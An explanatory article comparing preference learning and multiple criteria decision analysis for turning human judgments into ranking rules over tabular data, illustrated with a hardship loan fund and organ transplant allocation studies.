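# Learning human preferences for decision systems that use tabular data

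## Turning human judgments into a rule for ranking or sorting cases

Many organisations rank or sort people using tables in which each row describes one case and each column records something about it. Lenders do this with loan applicants, hospitals with patients, and transplant services with candidates for an organ. The considerations recorded in the columns often conflict, as when one patient is sicker but another has waited longer. The organisation then needs a rule for weighing them, and that rule has to come from human judgment.

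Two research fields offer ways to turn human judgments into a rule for ranking or sorting cases. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, fits statistical models to the choices people make. Multiple criteria decision analysis (MCDA), also called multiple criteria decision aiding, grew out of operations research and helps people or committees decide when criteria conflict. The best-known product of preference learning is the reward model, a formula that developers fit to people's choices and then use as the objective of an automated system. ChatGPT's training relied on one, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) note in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, a two-part survey of both fields. It is less clear whether reward models can set the trade-offs for a loan fund or a transplant list, and MCDA has older methods for doing so.

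### Predicting a fact and deciding what follows

Suppose a charity runs a hardship loan fund with more applicants than money. Its staff must judge whether each applicant will repay and whether that applicant should get the next loan. The fund records whether each borrower repays or defaults, so staff can later check their repayment forecasts. They can't check their decisions about who should get a loan in the same way, because the files show only whom earlier staff chose, not whom they should have chosen.

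Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, distinguishes predictive tasks from prescriptive ones. A predictive task estimates something that is true regardless of the prediction, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a patient has a disease. A prescriptive task chooses an action, such as a therapy, so there is no existing fact to compare the choice with. Nobody can verify that a therapy was the best choice, because that would require knowing how the same patient would have fared under every other therapy. Past decisions also make poor training labels, because they carry the biases of the people who made them and leave out the outcomes of the options not taken. For example, a loan fund never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Decisions also depend on one another when places are limited, because accepting one applicant can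 mean rejecting another.

A common way to avoid these difficulties is to predict something measurable and act when the prediction crosses a threshold. Choosing the threshold is then the value judgment. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, a 2025 paper on choosing such thresholds, gives a medical example. American doctors use a National Cancer Institute tool to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years. Guidelines recommend annual surveillance below a probability of 0.017 and some form of preventive treatment above it. The choice of 0.017 depends on how bad it is to treat a woman who would have stayed well, compared with not treating one who would have developed cancer, and the tool's accuracy cannot determine that. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) makes the choice visible by applying several threshold policies to one fixed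 risk model. Each policy strikes its own balance between catching high-risk cases, limiting the number of interventions and narrowing disparities between groups.

The same prediction can lead to different decisions. American courts use predictions that a defendant will fail to appear when they decide on detention before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these predictions are also used to recommend supervised release, which may mean counselling in one place and electronic monitoring in another. Liu and colleagues distinguish two aims that a single risk score does not separate. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help, Y(1) for the outcome with it, and X for the recorded facts. An institution that targets need ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], the outcome it expects if it does nothing. One that targets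 benefit ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference it expects its help to make. The applicant in the most trouble may not be the one a small loan would help most. Either aim is defensible, and better data on outcomes would show how much the two rankings differ but would not settle which aim to adopt. Liu and colleagues ask institutions to state their aim and debate it openly.

### Five applicants and the terms that describe them

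The loan fund records three things about each applicant: the probability of repayment (60 to 100%), hardship as scored by a caseworker (0 to 10), and weeks waited (0 to 20). Higher values count in the applicant's favour. The repayment probability is itself a prediction, so the fund's decision problem begins after the forecast is made.

Each applicant is an *alternative*, one of the cases or options that the fund is ranking, sorting or choosing between. Each of the three measures is a *criterion*, a column of the data, or a measure built from several columns, for which people agree that higher (or lower) values are better. A postcode is not a criterion, because people have not agreed which postcodes are better. Hüllermeier and Słowiński define a criterion as a function g that gives every alternative a number, so that anyone can compare alternatives a and b from one point of view by comparing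 g(a) with g(b). They also want the set of criteria to include everything relevant and count nothing twice.

Filling in the table and deciding how much each column matters are separate jobs. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British public bodies, assigns them to different roles. Subject matter experts supply evidence on how each option performs, and "decision stakeholders" supply preferences. One person may do both jobs, but not at the same time.

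| Applicant | Repayment (%) | Hardship | Weeks waited | Rescaled to 0–1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 7 | 10 | 0.500, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.560 |
| D | 90 | 5 | 2 | 0.750, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.545 |
| A | 95 | 2 | 4 | 0.875, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.538 |
| E | 75 | 6 | 16 | 0.375, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.528 |
| C | 70 | 9 | 6 | 0.250, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.455 |

One alternative *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Słowiński (2023), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning*, a lecture on the field, describes dominance as the only objective information that such a table contains. None of the five applicants dominates another, because in each of the ten pairs, each applicant is better than the other on at least one criterion. Any ranking the fund produces will therefore come from somebody's judgment.

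A *value function* turns that judgment into a formula: it gives each alternative a score such that preferred alternatives score higher. The simplest is a weighted sum. The fund first rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the bottom of the range and dividing by its length, so B's 80% becomes (80 − 60) / 40 = 0.5. It then multiplies each rescaled number by a weight and adds up. With weights of 0.5 for repayment, 0.3 for hardship and 0.2 for waiting, B scores

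0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.560.

The same sum for the others gives the order B, D, A, E, C. The first four scores are within 0.033 of each other, so the order is fragile. Equal weights would put E first and A last.

A *weight* sets how much a criterion contributes to the score. Together, the weights set exchange rates between criteria, which the literature calls substitution rates. One point of hardship adds 0.03 to an applicant's score, one percentage point of repayment adds 0.0125, and one week of waiting adds 0.01. The fund has therefore committed itself to treating a point of hardship as worth 2.4 percentage points of repayment, or three weeks of waiting. People easily misread a weight, such as "repayment counts for half", as a statement about importance in general.

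Those rates hold only for the stated ranges. If an analyst scales repayment over 0 to 100% instead of 60 to 100% and keeps the same weights, a point of hardship becomes worth six percentage points of repayment. E then comes first with 0.715, ahead of B with 0.710, and D drops from second place to fourth, although nobody's opinion has changed. This is why the British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* favours "swing weighting", which accounts for how significant the gap is between the best and worst performance on each criterion.

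Few people can state such rates when asked directly, and a weighted sum also requires each rate to stay constant over the whole range, so that the step from 60 to 65% matters exactly as much as the step from 95 to 100%. Analysts therefore often ask easier questions and infer people's preferences from the answers. *Elicitation* means asking people questions to learn their preferences. Much of it relies on the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person judges between two alternatives (should B or D come first?) or two criteria (does hardship matter more than waiting, and by how much?). Analysts can use the answers to choose a single winner, rank everyone, or sort applicants into ordered classes such as "fund now", "review" and "decline".

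Four approaches turn answers like these into a rule. For tabular data, a *reward model* is a value function that an analyst fits statistically to people's choices and an automated system then uses as its objective. The analyst commonly fits it with the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability of preferring one alternative to the difference between the two alternatives' scores. UTA, a family of methods named from the French for "additive utilities", uses linear programming to find a value function that reproduces a person's ranking of a few familiar cases. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from judgments of how many times more important one criterion is than another. Outranking methods treat one alternative as at least as good as another if enough criteria favour it and it is not too much worse on any of the rest, without computing a single overall score. Their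 main purpose is to limit *compensation*, in which a good value on one criterion makes up for a bad value on another. In the weighted sum above, for example, applicant A has almost no hardship but ranks third for a hardship fund because of excellent repayment prospects.

Of these, the reward model is the newest to allocation problems, but its use there is growing quickly. *AllotNet* (2026), a choice model for humanitarian aid, treats learning a reward from pairwise preferences as routine, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) applies pairwise questions to heart transplant policy.

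### Finding a preference or building one

What counts as an answer differs between the methods. Hüllermeier works in machine learning and Słowiński in MCDA, and their joint survey explains the two fields' views at length.

In preference learning, the analyst assumes that a preference already exists and estimates it from people's choices, which are treated as noisy evidence. Since any single answer may be wrong, the analyst wants many, usually from a whole population, and judges the model by how well it predicts on average. The analyst can assume little about the model's form because a lot of data can make up for weak assumptions.

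In the MCDA tradition that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, analysts assume instead that a decision-maker's preferences about the cases at hand "do not pre-exist" in the mind. Questions and provisional models and rankings help the person form them. The data come from one person or a well-defined group and are few, since people tire of answering, so the analyst compensates with stronger assumptions about the form of the model. The process succeeds when the decision-maker understands and accepts the recommendation, preferably after the analyst has checked how much it changes as the model's parameters vary within their range of uncertainty.

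The two schools handle conflicting answers differently. Suppose the fund's manager ranks B above D, D above A, and A above B. No value function can reproduce all three answers. An analyst of the first school treats at least one of them as an error, collects more comparisons, and fits the model that makes the whole set most probable. An analyst of the second school shows the manager the conflict and asks what she thinks now. Her reply may correct an earlier answer, or it may be a view she formed only when asked.

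There is some evidence that such views do form along the way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. Keswani and colleagues note that the standard techniques, including Bradley–Terry models, assume stable preferences. The sample was small, though, and two of the three comparisons each person faced came from an earlier study in which many people had reversed themselves on those same cases. The interviews show that the assumption can fail when laypeople face hard choices, but not how often it fails in routine decisions by professionals such as loan officers.

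The schools also differ less sharply in practice than in theory. Hüllermeier and Słowiński observe that MCDA increasingly builds its models from records of past decisions, much as machine learning does, and that machine learning has begun to keep a human in the loop. UTA also infers a model from examples, but it is constructive because of the conversation that accompanies the linear programme.

### What an experiment can settle

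Hüllermeier and Słowiński think it is "ill-founded" to compare the methods by running them all on the same problem and seeing which gives the best ranking. They argue that the two fields have no common context of use and that there is no objective truth for a ranking to match. The fields' methods also transform a person's answers in different ways, and the interactive steps introduce biases. In MCDA, both the model and the decision-maker are supposed to learn, and Hüllermeier and Słowiński hold that nobody can measure what the decision-maker learns. They therefore compare the fields' concepts and methodology: what people have to do, how much data the methods need, what form they assume a preference takes, and what counts as success.

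The point about missing truth is sound, so no one can claim that one method found the *right* order for the five applicants. The point about learning is weaker, because an analyst can at least ask people before and after whether they endorse a ranking and can explain it, though their answers are a crude measure. And a system that will score thousands of applicants has to freeze its rule eventually, even if the rule came out of a conversation. It is then fair to measure how well the rule predicts judgments that its makers did not use to fit it, which is called *held-out accuracy*. High accuracy shows that the rule agrees with the person, who may still have judged badly.

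Researchers already run narrower comparisons of this sort. In *ID-GMLM*, Meng, Meng and colleagues accept that comparisons between the two fields are mainly conceptual, so they test their system only against other hybrids of the two, on six public datasets with recorded classes. Researchers can also simulate a decision-maker with a known value function, generate answers from that function, and measure how closely each method recovers it.

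*On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses published and simulated judgments to compare ways of fitting UTADIS, the version of UTA that sorts cases into ordered classes. The methods use equivalent value functions but penalise mistakes differently. UTADIS minimises the total size of the shortfalls by which examples miss their class. One alternative minimises the squares of those shortfalls, and another maximises a statistical likelihood, as is common in machine learning. With 20 examples from a university ranking and no labelling errors, squaring beat UTADIS by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. When 10% of the examples were two or more classes away from where they belonged, squaring did up to 9.2 points worse, as expected, because its penalty grows quickly with the size of a miss. The likelihood method, once tuned, was significantly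 more accurate than squaring in 31 of 41 cases and less accurate in one. So even when the form of the value function stays the same, the better way to fit it depends on how many of the answers are badly wrong, which an analyst with 20 examples will seldom know in advance.

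## Choosing what people are asked to compare

### From columns to criteria

An organisation's records can rarely be used directly as criteria. Suppose the loan fund's application form asks for income, debts, number of children, postcode and date of application. Staff convert the date into weeks waited, feed income and debts into the repayment forecast, and have a caseworker score hardship from the whole form. In doing so, they make several value judgments before anyone compares two applicants.

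One of these judgments is the direction of preference. Large debts may show that an applicant needs help or that she will struggle to repay, and the fund cannot learn from the data which should count. Hospitals short of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic faced a similar ambiguity, because severe symptoms can mean greater need or worse prospects. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* reports surveys of the British public. In one, 525 people named features that should and should not affect who gets a ventilator. The five they most often named as relevant were severity, age, general health, prospect of recovery and having dependents. In another, 505 people said whether each of 30 features should count for a patient, against the patient or neither way. An organisation can ask its own staff and clients the same three-way question about every column in its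 data.

People who agree that a feature should raise a patient's priority may still disagree about how much each additional unit should count. Keswani and colleagues began their interviews about donated kidneys by asking which facts about a patient should matter. Most of the 20 participants wanted time on the waiting list to count, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of time spent suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four participants gave waiting time weight only once it entered that range. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. In all, ten of the 20 used a threshold or some other transformation. A weighted sum of the original columns adds the same amount for each extra year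 of waiting, and likewise for each extra child, so an analyst who wants to represent these views has to transform the columns first.

Two columns can also measure the same thing. Suppose each child adds a point to the caseworker's hardship score, and each point is worth 0.03 under the fund's weights. The fund then adds number of children as a fourth criterion, running from 0 to 5 with a weight of 0.1, and shrinks the other weights by a tenth to make room. Each child now adds 0.027 through hardship and 0.02 directly. The total of 0.047 is more than 50% higher than before, though nobody decided that children should count for more. In the kidney interviews, eight people used age as a stand-in for life expectancy after a transplant, so a table with both columns may count youth twice. An analyst can check by asking whether age would still matter between two patients who would gain the same number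 of years.

Five participants worried that using age at all would be discriminatory, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked. Columns that stand in for such traits are harder to deal with. Many participants thought obesity relevant because it affects surgery, but others urged caution because poverty or genetics may cause it. Three participants in *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit ratings, wanted the model to ignore gender, foreign-worker status, length of residence and telephone ownership, which they considered irrelevant. Removing one column does not remove related information from the others. Length of residence, for example, may help to identify recent immigrants.

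People may also want a column to count only up to a point. Some participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) wanted certain features to have low importance, or insisted that one feature should not outweigh another. The loan fund could write such a view as a constraint, for instance that the weight on waiting may never exceed the weight on hardship, and keep it even if people's later choices conflict with it.

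A column may help predict outcomes but be irrelevant to deciding which outcome is better. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) use the full record of a patient with Parkinson's disease, including ethnicity, to predict how each drug will work. Clinicians then compare pairs of outcomes, such as one with more tremor and one with worse cognition, knowing only the patient's sex, age group and duration of disease. They see the age group because age can legitimately change how much of a side effect is tolerable, but not ethnicity, which has no bearing on whether tremor is worse than cognitive impairment.

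That separation is harder to keep in a loan fund, because the fund's forecast helps to decide who gets no loan, while the Parkinson's forecast helps to choose a patient's drug. If an applicant's postcode lowers her forecast by ten percentage points, her score falls by 0.125, which is more than she would gain from four extra points of hardship. The fund therefore has to agree on what goes into the forecast as well as on the list of criteria.

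### Comparing cases, criteria or outcomes

With the criteria settled, the analyst can ask people to compare two cases, two criteria, or two long-run outcomes of a whole policy.

A case question for the loan fund might be whether B or D should get the next loan. On the rescaled criteria, B is 0.25 worse than D on repayment, 0.2 better on hardship and 0.4 better on waiting. If the manager picks B, and a weighted sum describes her views, then

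0.2 × w(hardship) + 0.4 × w(waiting) > 0.25 × w(repayment).

Each answer rules out some sets of weights. The manager never has to state a weight, and the task resembles her ordinary work. But her answer doesn't show why she chose B. She may care about B's hardship or think that D could borrow elsewhere.

In a criterion question, people say which matters more, hardship or waiting. Three criteria make only three pairs, so this is quick. The US organ transplant network used such questions to set weights for lung allocation. It asked people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, is more important "if all else is considered equal", but its instructions don't specify how large a difference in distance to imagine. Someone who says that hardship matters more than waiting may be comparing one point of hardship with one week of waiting, or the full ten-point range with the full 20-week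 range, and these imply different weights. Criterion questions also don't show whether the importance of one criterion depends on another, as when waiting matters only for people in serious hardship.

An outcome question describes what a policy would achieve over time. For instance, an analyst could ask the manager to choose between a year in which borrowers repay 92% of loans and their average hardship is 4, and one in which they repay 85% and their average hardship is 7. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue for such questions in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They say that case and criterion questions confuse means with ends, because they ask people to help design the allocation mechanism when people's views are about its results. In their view, analysts should ask people which results they want and have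 a computer find the rule that best delivers those results.

Outcome questions also have drawbacks. The analyst needs a model that predicts what each rule would do, and people can only express concerns that appear on the list of outcomes. People are also not used to choosing between totals and averages, and simple formulas may describe their choices badly. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2026) asked Israelis for their ideal division of a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of budgets that fell short of it. Only 1,778 of 3,408 responses passed the attention checks. The researchers tested five standard formulas for how far a budget falls short of the ideal. For each formula, there was at least one test in which fewer than a quarter of participants followed it in 90% or more of their choices. Almost 90% of participants satisfied a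 much weaker condition, roughly that moving a budget straight towards their ideal improves it. These results are a reason to test a weighted sum of transplant outcomes before relying on it. They don't refute it, because a budget differs from a transplant system in that more money for one ministry means less for another.

### How people choose between two patients

The kidney interviews show how people reason when they answer case questions. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that designs rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant then compared three pairs of patients, described by expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The interviewers built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant, with one feature favouring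 each patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone, and participants split 14 to 6 on the second and 12 to 8 on the third.

Few participants weighed every feature. Many first discarded differences they thought were too small to matter. One ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and chose based on expected years of life. Some then went down a ranking of features and based their choice on the first one that differed enough between the patients. Others gave each patient points for every feature in their favour, sometimes with extra points for the important ones. The weight participants gave a feature could also depend on the rest of the case. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair because the patients were closer on other features.

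At the end, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, from gut feeling to adding up weights, and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Many chose adding up weights as the best match, but they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much. Some also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models leave out much of this reasoning. The interviews support that conclusion about how people describe their reasoning, but three choices per person are too few to show how badly a weighted sum would predict their choices. People's explanations may also differ from what drove those choices. The interviews are more useful to an analyst writing questions because they show that the size of the differences matters. If two applicants differ by one week and one point, the manager's choice may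 show only that the manager ignores both differences.

The participants also struggled to decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, went back to the transcripts and found signs of this, such as arguing back and forth, hedging or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight people showed such signs on at least two of the three pairs. An analyst can allow "undecided" as an answer, as the next section discusses. But Flanigan and Si have a second objection to case questions that applies even to people who answer without hesitation.

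### Concerns about the whole rule

People can have preferences about the pattern of a rule's decisions. They may want every group to get a fair share, nobody to fall too far behind, or similar applicants to get the same answer. Flanigan and Si call such concerns inseparable, because which decision best satisfies them in one case depends on the rule's decisions in the others.

An example adapted from theirs shows the difficulty. The loan fund has two equal loans to make. For each loan, one applicant from the north of the city competes with one from the south. The manager mainly wants both districts to get a loan, and she gives this a weight of 0.9. She also mildly prefers the north, so she gives a weight of 0.1 to the share of loans that go there.

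| First loan | Second loan | Both districts served (0.9) | Share going north (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

An analyst asks her who should get the first loan. Her main concern favours the north if the second loan is going south, and the south if it is going north. She isn't told where the second loan is going, and the two possibilities have equal and opposite effects on her answer. That leaves only her mild preference, so she answers "north". She gives the same answer about the second loan. A model fitted to these answers sends both loans north and scores 0.10 by her own standards, when 0.95 was possible.

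Flanigan and Si prove that when a concern cancels exactly, an analyst cannot learn its weight from any number of case-by-case choices. A concern that cancels only in part can mislead the analyst. Suppose the manager's sole aim is for 55% of loans to go north and 45% south. Two southern loans would miss that target by more than two northern ones, so she cares more about avoiding two southern loans and again answers "north" both times. The fitted model again allocates no loans to the south, though she wanted a nearly even split.

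The argument depends on how people fill in the missing context. Flanigan and Si assume that a person considers every way the rest of the rule might behave and gives them all equal weight. But a manager who knows that the last three loans went to the north will probably answer with that in mind. An analyst can also supply the context by adding a column for the number of loans each district has had this year. This should work for shares that staff can count as they go, but it helps less with equal treatment, which requires comparing decisions. The proof shows only what can go wrong and doesn't estimate how much real models lose.

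Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly how the rule should and should not behave, turning each statement into a formula, and using comparisons only to find the weights. They have not yet tried this with real participants, and they acknowledge that the translation could go wrong. For example, "Both districts should get something" might mean at least one loan each or equal shares, and the manager may not have decided which she means.

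### The heart transplant study

Outcome questions avoid part of this problem, because a group's access to transplants can be one of the outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues tested them on the American system for allocating donor hearts. They chose six measures of the system's performance with advice from clinicians. Respondents saw two hypothetical sets of results side by side and chose one or answered "too close to call". In one pair, the second option had 0.7 more years of life gained per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for socio-economically disadvantaged patients.

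The researchers assumed that each person's preferences follow a weighted sum. They prove that the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of measures if they assumed only that people prefer more of each good thing. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and needed 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74) to reach its target precision. The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates.

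Each respondent then answered ten random held-out questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the 12 "too close to call" responses. About two thirds of the errors were small, and accuracy rises to 91.2% if errors of up to 0.1 in score are counted as correct. That allowance is generous, because the scores of the current policy and the study's optimised policy differed by only 0.133.

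The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions, so the accuracy figures cover only the 54% who finished. If the others quit because they found the trade-offs impossible or objectionable, a weighted sum probably fits the public less well than it fits the people who finished.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether large language models, which are not tied to a weighted sum, could predict answers better. They gave three models the answers and written explanations of the 13 respondents who had explained their choices. The best combination of model and method predicted 79.2% of the held-out answers and the worst 64.6%, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights. The best combination was only four answers out of 130 behind the linear weights, and at least two of the three language models were small, so this is modest evidence for the weighted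 sum. The result is also compatible with the kidney interviews, because a person who discards small differences and decides on the most important remaining feature can still make choices that a weighted sum usually predicts.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and, using records from January to March 2019, trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. They then simulated April to December 2019 under the network's policy, the current policy, and a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

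| Outcome | Range | Average weight | Current policy | Life-years-only policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5–22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 40–100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 20–80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
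| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 20–80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart (fewer is better) | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Total score | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

"Biologically disadvantaged" patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a matching heart harder to find. The researchers calculated the best achievable score, 0.466, by allocating the hearts with full knowledge of every future donor and patient. The current policy reached 66% of that score and the optimised policy reached 95%.

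Both ratios use the panel's averaged weights, so they measure how closely each policy serves the average preferences of 26 people from academic communities. The current policy's designers never set out to maximise those preferences. Another panel could produce different ratios, and even these respondents disagreed widely. Their weights on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The ratios also depend on where the scales start, because a weighted sum has no natural zero. Adding 0.5 to every score would not change anyone's ranking of the policies, but it would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.84.

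Most of the improvement over the current policy has little to do with the survey, because life years account for about nine tenths of it with these weights and ranges. The life-years-only policy reached 0.92 of the best score without using anyone's weights. Eliciting preferences raised that to 0.95, mainly by giving more transplants to socio-economically disadvantaged patients. The life years are predictions from survival models, so the gain is only as reliable as those models.

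These six measures would miss some of what the kidney participants cared about. Several wanted to hold smoking, drinking or past crimes against a patient, and others thought that unfair. These are views about what a person deserves, and two policies with identical totals could treat such patients very differently. A weighted sum of outcomes also can't express a target share for a group, because a higher transplant rate for that group always increases the sum.

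The heart study could also use a national registry with records going back to 1987 to simulate each policy's effects. A small loan fund has no comparable records. It can still learn weights from comparisons between applicants, but it has to ask separately what share of loans each district should get and add the answer to the rule as a constraint.

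## Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose the manager of the loan fund has answered a few questions about which of two applicants should get the next loan. The Bradley–Terry model links her answers to scores. If applicants a and b score s(a) and s(b), the probability that she picks a is

P(a over b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability of choosing a is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as a's lead grows. With weights of 5 for repayment, 3 for hardship and 2 for waiting on the rescaled criteria, B scores 5.6, A 5.375 and C 4.55. The model therefore predicts that the manager will pick B over A with probability σ(0.225) = 0.556, and B over C with probability σ(1.05) = 0.741.

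The model makes the strong assumption that log-odds add across comparisons. With these weights, the log-odds of B over D are 0.15 and those of D over A are 0.075, so the log-odds of B over A must be 0.225. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) derives additive rules of this kind from a few conditions, mainly that the order of presentation makes no difference and that the probabilities of choosing B over D and D over A determine the probability of choosing B over A. The logistic curve in particular follows if adding a third applicant never changes the odds between the first two.

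The model treats inconsistent answers as the result of chance. With these weights, the manager's earlier cycle (B above D, D above A, A above B) has a probability of 0.124.

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. With a weighted sum, only the difference between the two rows matters. Write d for the chosen applicant's row minus the rejected applicant's row. The log-likelihood and its gradient, summed over all answers, are

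L(w) = Σ log σ(w · d)

∇L(w) = Σ (1 − σ(w · d)) d.

This is logistic regression on differences between rows, with no intercept, so any statistics package can fit it. Adding an intercept would correct for a habit of picking whichever applicant appears first, a correction that *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces to a 1977 paper. In a gradient step, each answer moves the weights in the direction of its own d, and moves them further if the model had given that answer a lower probability.

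Suppose all weights start at zero and the manager has given one answer, "B over A". Here d = (−0.375, 0.5, 0.3), and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5. One gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (−0.19, 0.25, 0.15). The weight on repayment is negative because the manager chose B despite B's worse repayment prospects. These weights would rank C first and A last, and they would lower an applicant's score whenever her repayment prospects improved. More answers may correct the sign. If the manager had also picked D over C, the same step would give (0.06, 0.05, 0.05). With few answers the sign may stay wrong, so analysts often forbid negative weights. The fund has already agreed that higher repayment counts in an applicant's favour, so the analyst can impose this constraint without asking about it again.

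Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) study another kind of monotonicity in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*: choosing a over b should raise a's score and lower b's. Many widely used models don't guarantee this. For example, a step from zero on "E over B" raises the score of B, the loser, from 0 to 0.009, because B has also waited a long time and the step mainly raises scores for long waits. They identify conditions under which a class of linear models does guarantee this monotonicity, and their models were more accurate, especially with little data.

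### Straight lines, curves, trees and networks

An additive model replaces each straight line in a weighted sum with a curve, so it can represent a manager for whom waiting counts only after ten weeks. Other models let criteria interact, so that waiting can matter more for people in serious hardship. The Choquet integral, which *Modelling Human Decision Behaviour with Preference Learning* fits to pairwise choices, captures interactions by giving a weight to every group of criteria. This requires six free parameters for three criteria but 1,022 for ten. Tree ensembles and neural networks can approximate almost any pattern.

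Cousins and colleagues compared several models on choices between kidney patients, made by two groups of real people and five simulated people who followed rules such as "one point for having any dependents". They fitted each model separately to each person, using 70% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out answers.

| Model | First group (15 people) | Second group (40 people) | Simulated people | What a reader can see |
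|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% | One weight per feature |
| Additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% | One curve per feature |
| Monotone additive model | 90% | 90% | 89% | One curve per feature, which may depend on one other feature |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% | A flow chart |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% | Nothing directly |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% | Nothing directly |

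For the real people, no model beat logistic regression by more than a point. Fitting curves helped with the simulated people, whose rules contained thresholds. Cousins and colleagues' monotone model did better than the ordinary additive model in every column, probably because fixing the direction of each curve leaves less to learn from a few hundred answers.

The monotone model's main advantage is that it can show patterns in a person's preferences that a single weight per feature would hide. For one participant, it was 78% accurate and logistic regression was 76% accurate, a difference within the margin of error. But its curves showed that a patient having one dependent rather than none mattered far more to this participant than having two rather than one, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The participant could confirm or reject both findings.

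Some people in the kidney interviews ignored small differences in waiting time, a habit that no score can reproduce. If a gap of two weeks never affects the score, then 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 weeks must all score the same, and waiting time never counts. A curve can have a threshold at a particular waiting time, but not one for the size of the gap between two waiting times.

Flexible models do better with large datasets. In *RUMBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2024) modelled more than 80,000 journeys in London by foot, bicycle, car or public transport. Their method builds each curve from boosted trees, small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and it can force a curve to fall as cost or travel time rises. The linear model gave the chosen option a typical (geometric mean) probability of 49%, compared with 51% for RUMBoost and 52% for unconstrained boosted trees. RUMBoost's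 readable curves therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that unconstrained trees made over the linear model.

The choice of model also changed the implied exchange rates. In the linear model, an hour of driving time was worth £40, while RUMBoost's estimates peaked at around £17.50. An organisation that plans to publish its exchange rates should check whether a different model gives similar rates, even if the predictions barely differ.

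Neural networks need still more data. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared a network with a simple choice model on 12 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a driverless car should spare. The network became more accurate than the simple model only after about 100,000 answers, and with all the data its accuracy was 77.4%, against 76.3% for the simple model. The researchers examined where the network did better and found that people treated some comparisons, such as humans against animals, as special cases. Adding six such features raised the simple model's accuracy to 77.1%. In a longer paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), the network had over 3,000 parameters and the basic choice model had 22. These models all pool many people's answers, so disagreement between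 people limits their accuracy.

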